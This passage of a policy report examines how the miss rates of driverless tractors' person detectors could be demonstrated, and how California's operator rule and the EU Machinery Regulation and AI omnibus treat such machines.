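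The two sides disagree most where the required level is too high to test. At level e, the example tractor would need 300,000 encounters without a miss, which few manufacturers could stage. Those who trust the process would accept careful development and a smaller test instead. But a smaller test cannot distinguish a detector that meets level e from one that misses ten times as many people, and no project described here has shown that its process can. The manufacturer would do better to claim only the miss rate it has measured and reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as lowering the tractor's speed or adding an independent second sensor.

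## Operating records and the decisions of regulators

A manufacturer that cannot stage 30,000 encounters might instead cite its machines' operating record, such as years of work without an injury. But California's workplace regulator first asked for injury data on driverless farm machines in 2019, and the evidence it has received since has not satisfied it.

### What the published records contain

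The farm-policy news service Agri-Pulse reported that in 2025 a California advisory committee looked for injuries involving driverless tractors and found almost no hard data from the state or abroad. The main reason is that accident reporting systems do not distinguish driverless tractors from conventional ones, so if a tractor runs over a worker, the statistics may not show whether anyone was driving it. The lack of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that none happened.

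Driverless trucks have a longer record in mines. Nick Tindall of the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) told California regulators that these trucks had logged more than nine million miles, according to Agri-Pulse. At an assumed average of 30 km/h, that is about 480,000 hours. If the trucks detected every person in their path during that time, the record rules out only rates above 6 × 10⁻⁶ missed detections per hour, which is within level b. AEM's figure also came without counts of collisions, near misses or people in the trucks' path. Mines also differ from farms because operators can control who enters the haul roads, and there are no tall crops to hide a person.

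Even operating hours are hard to find for field robots. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six Thorvald robots from Saga Robotics that treat 200 acres of Californian vineyard with ultraviolet light to suppress mildew. They work after dark, controlled by a person in the field. The same model had already worked three seasons in vineyards on the state's Central Coast. The newspaper reports acres and seasons but no operating hours, stops or near misses. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, keeps no inventory of driverless machines and hears about new ones through growers, public announcements and field days.

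To be useful as evidence of reliability, an operating record would have to state how many people came into the machine's path, in what weather and crop, and how many of them the detector missed. An independent observer would have to count the misses.

### Why hours in an empty field count for little

Monarch Tractor ran a long trial of driverless tractors in California. In a 2024 memo, the head of the state's workplace safety agency dismissed the trial because no workers were in the fields when the tractors operated, Agri-Pulse reported.

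The arithmetic supports this decision. If nobody enters the tractor's path during a trial, the detector will record no misses even if it is switched off. In a field where pickers step into the tractor's path once an hour, a 1,000-hour trial contains 1,000 encounters. If the detector misses nobody, that trial rules out miss probabilities above about 1 in 330. On the example tractor's arable field, with one encounter per 100 hours, it would take 100,000 hours to collect the same evidence.

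Empty hours still show how often the tractor stops needlessly, whether it stays inside its boundary and how often the checks find a broken camera. They also show what share of the work happens in dust or low sun, which the manufacturer needs for its operational profile.

A manufacturer can also rely on people rarely entering the field. Suppose someone enters once every 10,000 hours. With no detector at all, the tractor would endanger a person 10⁻⁴ times an hour, the upper limit of level a. A detector that misses 1 person in 100 would lower this to 10⁻⁶, the upper limit of level d, and a crew can demonstrate that miss rate with about 300 encounters. But to show that people enter so rarely, the manufacturer would also need about 30,000 hours without anyone entering and a reliable way of noticing anyone who does.

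### California's operator requirement

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls." If the machine is following a furrow at up to 2 mph (0.9 m/s), the operator may instead walk alongside, no more than 10 feet from the controls and with a good view of the path and of any workers nearby. The rule dates from the 1970s and has no equivalent in federal law. According to Agri-Pulse, it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines.

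The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, can change the rule. The state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health, known as Cal/OSHA, evaluates each proposal first.

In November 2018, AEM petitioned to allow driverless machines as long as users followed the manufacturer's instructions. Berg (2019), writing for Cal/OSHA in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, recommended refusing the petition. Cal/OSHA had asked AEM for information, including injury data and the places where such machines were in commercial use. AEM supplied none of it, explaining that the data did not exist and that no machine yet complied with ISO 18497.

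Cal/OSHA also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, who demonstrated two prototype vehicles. He was not certain that the technology would protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. These doubts match the results from the NREC orchards, where detectors did worst with unusual postures and hidden people. Weather can also affect lidar and satellite positioning, and cameras need enough light. Vougioukas thought that farm vehicles in general still needed a human on board who could intervene.

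The evaluation includes one warning system that does not depend on seeing people. A mushroom producer was testing it because a worker on foot had died in a 2018 accident with a large driven vehicle. A vehicle fitted with the system creates a low-frequency magnetic field, and workers wear receivers that sound an alarm when the vehicle is within a set distance. Dust and maize would not hide a worker from the system, so as a second channel on a driverless tractor it might fail in different conditions from the cameras. It would not protect a walker without a receiver.

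The board refused the petition in 2019. Berg told the industry to reapply when it had data that "conclusively demonstrates" that the machines are safe. No test can conclusively show that a learned detector is safe, because even 3 million encounters without a miss are consistent with a small but nonzero miss rate. The regulator could have made the request achievable by specifying a maximum miss rate and a confidence level.

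### Monarch's petition

Monarch's chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, filed a second petition in December 2021. It was more specific than the first, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's proposed decision. Under the petition, a new technology would first work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on the tractor, then another 500 hours, spread over all four seasons, with nobody on board and a remote operator on site. Any close call, incident or injury would prevent the technology from moving on to the next stage. The tractor would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 m) of it, whatever implement it was pulling.

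Requiring four seasons was sensible because it would expose the detector to different crops and light. But 1,000 hours are far too few. Even if the detector missed no one, they would rule out only rates above 3 × 10⁻³ missed detections per hour, which is 30 times the upper limit of level a. With one encounter per 100 hours, the two stages would contain about ten encounters, and a detector that misses 1 person in 10 would have a 35% chance of missing no one. The 500 hours without a driver would include about one encounter per season.

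The 7-foot rule is stricter than ARRNet's 0.3 m clearance. The example tractor would have to detect a person at least 9.6 m away on dry ground instead of 7.8 m. The extra distance could also protect someone from a wide implement, though a cultivator that sticks out more than 7 feet on each side would still reach them.

Cal/OSHA again recommended refusal because it considered the dataset too small to conclude that a driverless tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. This is a reasonable standard, but nobody had measured how safe human operators are. To apply it, Cal/OSHA would need to know how often drivers fail to notice a person in their path, and accident records omit the cases in which that person got out of the way.

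The board's staff were more favourable and recommended an advisory committee to discuss, among other things, benchmarks for detecting people, rules for restarting and sensor maintenance. But the board sided with Cal/OSHA in 2022 and called rulemaking premature. It was waiting for a trial that Cal/OSHA had just allowed Monarch to run under a temporary experimental variance, an exemption for gathering safety data. Cal/OSHA dismissed that trial two years later for lack of workers in the fields.

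### The 2024 memo and the advisory committee

Cal/OSHA officially dropped its opposition to driverless farm vehicles in August 2024, after talks with manufacturers and academics and several demonstrations. Its chief, Debra Lee, recommended starting with machines under 500 pounds (227 kg) and 20 horsepower that move no faster than 2 mph. A machine at these limits has about 90 joules of kinetic energy, while a 10-tonne tractor at 5 m/s has about 1,400 times as much. The limits would reduce the harm from a missed detection and shorten the stopping distance to about 0.9 m with the example tractor's brakes. But they would exclude most farm work, and even the Thorvald robots, which weigh about 900 pounds each, would be too heavy.

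Lee's limits were only a suggestion for future rules. For now, a 2024 memo allows driverless tractors and other farm vehicles, light or heavy, only when no workers are in the "zone of danger", which Agri-Pulse describes as essentially limiting them to empty fields. Godwin similarly thinks that a field without employees is not a "place of employment" under Cal/OSHA's jurisdiction, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this reading when The Mendocino Voice reported it. The memo's limit concerns employees, so it does little to protect a child or a walker who enters from a footpath.

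In November 2024, the board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data. Growers, manufacturers, unions, farmworker groups, engineers and state agencies took part. The committee met three times, and afterwards the staff set out four options:

1. Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
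3. Require Cal/OSHA's approval before anyone sells or uses a driverless machine commercially, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule for now.

The third option would produce the most useful record, provided that the reports also covered encounters in which nothing went wrong. Twenty near misses could be an alarming safety record or an excellent one, depending on whether the machines had encountered 100 people or 100,000.

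The committee last met in August 2025, and Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists its next meeting as undetermined. Monarch gave notice of 97 layoffs in November 2025. The Mendocino Voice found no item on driverless farm equipment in the board's agendas from January to August 2026, and the board had not formally begun to write a rule.

### What growers, manufacturers and farmworkers argue

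Growers and manufacturers say that the rule keeps people in dangerous jobs, because a driverless sprayer exposes no driver to pesticide and no driver can be killed when a driverless tractor rolls over. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, told the board that autonomous tractors had made production more efficient and that the staff loved them. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called it absurd that the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already work without a rider.

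At least half of the accidents on manually operated farm machines happen when people climb on or off, according to KAN, the German commission on safety standards. A driverless machine would prevent many of these accidents and reduce exposure to dust, heat and vibration. These benefits would go mainly to the former driver, but the machine would pose a new risk to everyone else in the field. A regulator would need the rates of both prevented and new injuries to judge whether total injuries would fall.

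Manufacturers also object to slow approvals. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers expects that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. The investor Connie Bowen told the board that young companies raise enough money for about 18 months at a time and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Neither argument addresses how often a detector misses someone. But the speed of approval does matter for learned detectors, because a developer may have retrained the network by the time the regulator decides.

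Farmworker advocates and unions doubt the safety evidence. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation warned that dust and mud could cover the sensors and that branches could damage them. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation said that the only evidence of safety was "self-reported data from the industry". David Harrison, a labour member of the board, feared that regulators would put employees at risk to collect data. Berg was concerned that robots would set the pace of work and push people into heat illness and strain injuries, a problem that even a perfect detector would not solve.

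The objection to self-reported data is strong. The manufacturer knows how its fleet performs but has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful cases as harmless. Under Monarch's proposal, a single reported close call would have kept its product from advancing, which would have given the company a strong incentive not to report one. John Shutske, an agricultural safety engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was among those who recommended black-box recording of near misses, which would let outsiders check the manufacturer's count, and a final review of each model that will work near people.

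### Collecting the data without removing the driver

Miiller described the result as an impasse. The unions want data from Californian farms with workers present, and the law forbids the driverless operation that would produce them.

Section 3441(b) requires an operator at the controls, but it does not stop the tractor from also carrying a detector. A manufacturer could therefore still test its detector on driven tractors. It could fit them with cameras, run the detector in the background while the driver steers and brakes as usual, and later have someone check the recordings for people the detector missed. If 100 such tractors each worked 500 hours a year among pickers, with one encounter an hour, they would record 50,000 encounters a year.

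These encounters would not be independent, because the same pickers would appear repeatedly, so the manufacturer would have to spread the tractors over many farms. The driver would also often slow down or turn before the tractor reached the distance at which the detector has to report the person. Testers would have to exclude those cases or estimate what the detector would have done. But the recordings would show how often the driver failed to notice someone, so Cal/OSHA could make the comparison with a human operator that it said it could not make in 2022.

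Testing with a driver on board cannot show how a driverless tractor behaves when it restarts after a stop or loses its connection to a remote supervisor. Testers can stage those situations with dummies in an otherwise empty field, and the 2024 memo appears to allow this.

### The European Union's Machinery Regulation

The European Union sets conditions for selling a machine instead of requiring an operator. Its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. The old directive assumed that a driver rode on the machine, walked beside it or steered it remotely. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) published a marked-up version of the new law that lists this assumption among the reasons for change, along with doubts that manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

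The new law covers "autonomous mobile machinery". Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, define this as mobile machinery that ensures all its essential safety functions in its travel and working area without constant interaction with an operator. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by Europe's farm machinery makers, such a machine must travel safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. It may have a supervisor, who receives its alerts and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Few arable fields are fenced to keep people out, so most field machines will depend on obstacle detection.

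The law excludes tractors that fall under Regulation 167/2013, the separate law on tractors, and parts designed for them, but it does not exclude machinery mounted on them. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that Regulation 167/2013 does not address autonomous vehicles. The maker of a driverless tractor must therefore first find out which law applies, and a different one may apply to a purpose-built robot that does the same work.

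The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, to minimise the risks. Its general requirements for control systems do not specify a failure rate. They state that a fault in the hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. This rule suits a stuck valve better than a neural network that fails to detect a child even though nothing has broken. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the machine must come as close as possible to meeting them. Because the requirements give no number, a manufacturer and an assessor can disagree about whether 1 miss in 1,000 is close enough.

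Test protocols could give regulators a common basis for their decisions. Japan's agricultural research organisation, NARO, tests whether a supervised tractor stops for standard obstacles in front of and behind it. The French ARPA protocols also test machines in artificial fog and rain, and use a heated child dummy that stands or lies in the field. Piovaccari and colleagues consider both good starting points but note that no internationally recognised certification exists. Like ARRNet's tests, these protocols can show that a machine is able to detect a person, but measuring how often it fails to would take many repetitions.

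### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among six categories that receive its strictest treatment, compulsory assessment by a notified body. A notified body is an outside organisation authorised to judge whether products comply. Machinery with such a system built in also needs this assessment, but only for that system.

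The law does not define "self-evolving". Some networks keep learning in operation, but most developers freeze a network's parameters after training, before they install it. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that these frozen networks count as self-evolving too, because the law is concerned with a system's ability to respond to new patterns using what it has learned, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from this broad reading. Piovaccari and colleagues, who do not sell assessments, also place autonomous machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems in the strict category, without an exception for frozen networks.

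Two other passages in the law fit the narrow reading better, because they concern machines that change after sale, and a frozen network does not change. One requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The other forbids the machine from changing its own settings dangerously, including during a "learning phase".

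The consequences depend on whether the manufacturer buys the detector or builds it in. "Protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" are in a second, less strict category. According to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), their makers can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are those the EU recognises as evidence of compliance.

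| Detector with a frozen network | If it counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body required | Own declaration possible, but only with harmonised standards that cover everything relevant |
| Built into the machine by its maker | Notified body required for the detection system | Possibly in neither category, so no notified body required |

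EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation, so the maker of a detector sold separately currently needs a notified body under either reading. The narrow reading could, however, remove the outside check for a built-in detector.

The official answer may come from guidance. The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from a body that coordinates Europe's notified bodies, include a sheet on these two strict categories. The European Commission's guide to the regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

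A frozen network is easier to test than one that keeps learning, but reviewers cannot check either kind against a specification, so the reason for an outside assessment applies to both. The law's criteria support this view, because they allow the Commission to put a category that poses a serious risk on the strict list when existing risk-assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology.

Under the law, a change is a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its detector every winter would therefore not be making a substantial modification, but each new version still needs a new count of encounters.

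The classification also affects what the machine must record. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to work with some autonomy must record data on their software's safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. After a collision, these data could show whether the detector reported the person too late or not at all. But if they contain only the detector's outputs, a missed child would look the same as an empty field, so investigators would also need the images. The law provides for these records only to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, so they will not automatically be combined into a fleet record that anyone can study.

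### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, also sets requirements for high-risk systems. A learned detector that protects people from a machine could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which ended most of this overlap by making the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI in machines. The Commission must use a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

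Industry had asked for the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, says the change saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. This is an upper figure from a supporter of the change. For comparison, a crew of three, each paid an assumed €50 an hour, could stage the example tractor's 30,000 encounters for about €375,000 in wages. If the saving is real and manufacturers spend it on testing, the change could improve the evidence.

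European trade unions opposed it. The European Trade Union Confederation, writing in Social Europe, describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. The confederation fears that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them, and that the rules for machinery will remain unsettled until August 2028.

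The same regulation postpones the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other products to the same date, so machinery would have had to wait anyway, and the fear of a two-year gap is partly mistaken. Moving machinery to separate requirements does make the outcome less certain, because the Commission must now write them well and on time, whereas the AI Act's requirements would have taken effect automatically. EUROGIP, which follows workplace risks in Europe, also expects the result to depend on what the Commission's delegated act contains. The German commission KAN notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the proposal to move machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

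In its position from June 2025, KAN judges current assistance systems insufficient for detecting people. These systems are optional aids that help a driver notice someone near the machine, and EU machinery law does not treat them as protective devices. A manufacturer therefore cannot remove the driver and rely on the driver's warning system alone. KAN also wants the tractor's safety system to detect which implement is attached and to prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe. For the example tractor, this would help with a cultivator that is wider than the programmed stopping zone.

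KAN represents employers as well as employees, so its call for better detection is made on behalf of both. It asks for people to be detected "sufficiently reliably" but does not say how many misses that allows. The delegated act could also omit a limit, because the AI Act provisions it has to reflect set no miss rate for person detectors. Those provisions do include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission also required manufacturers to report how many people their machines encountered, and in what conditions, Europe would have the operating record that California has been waiting for.
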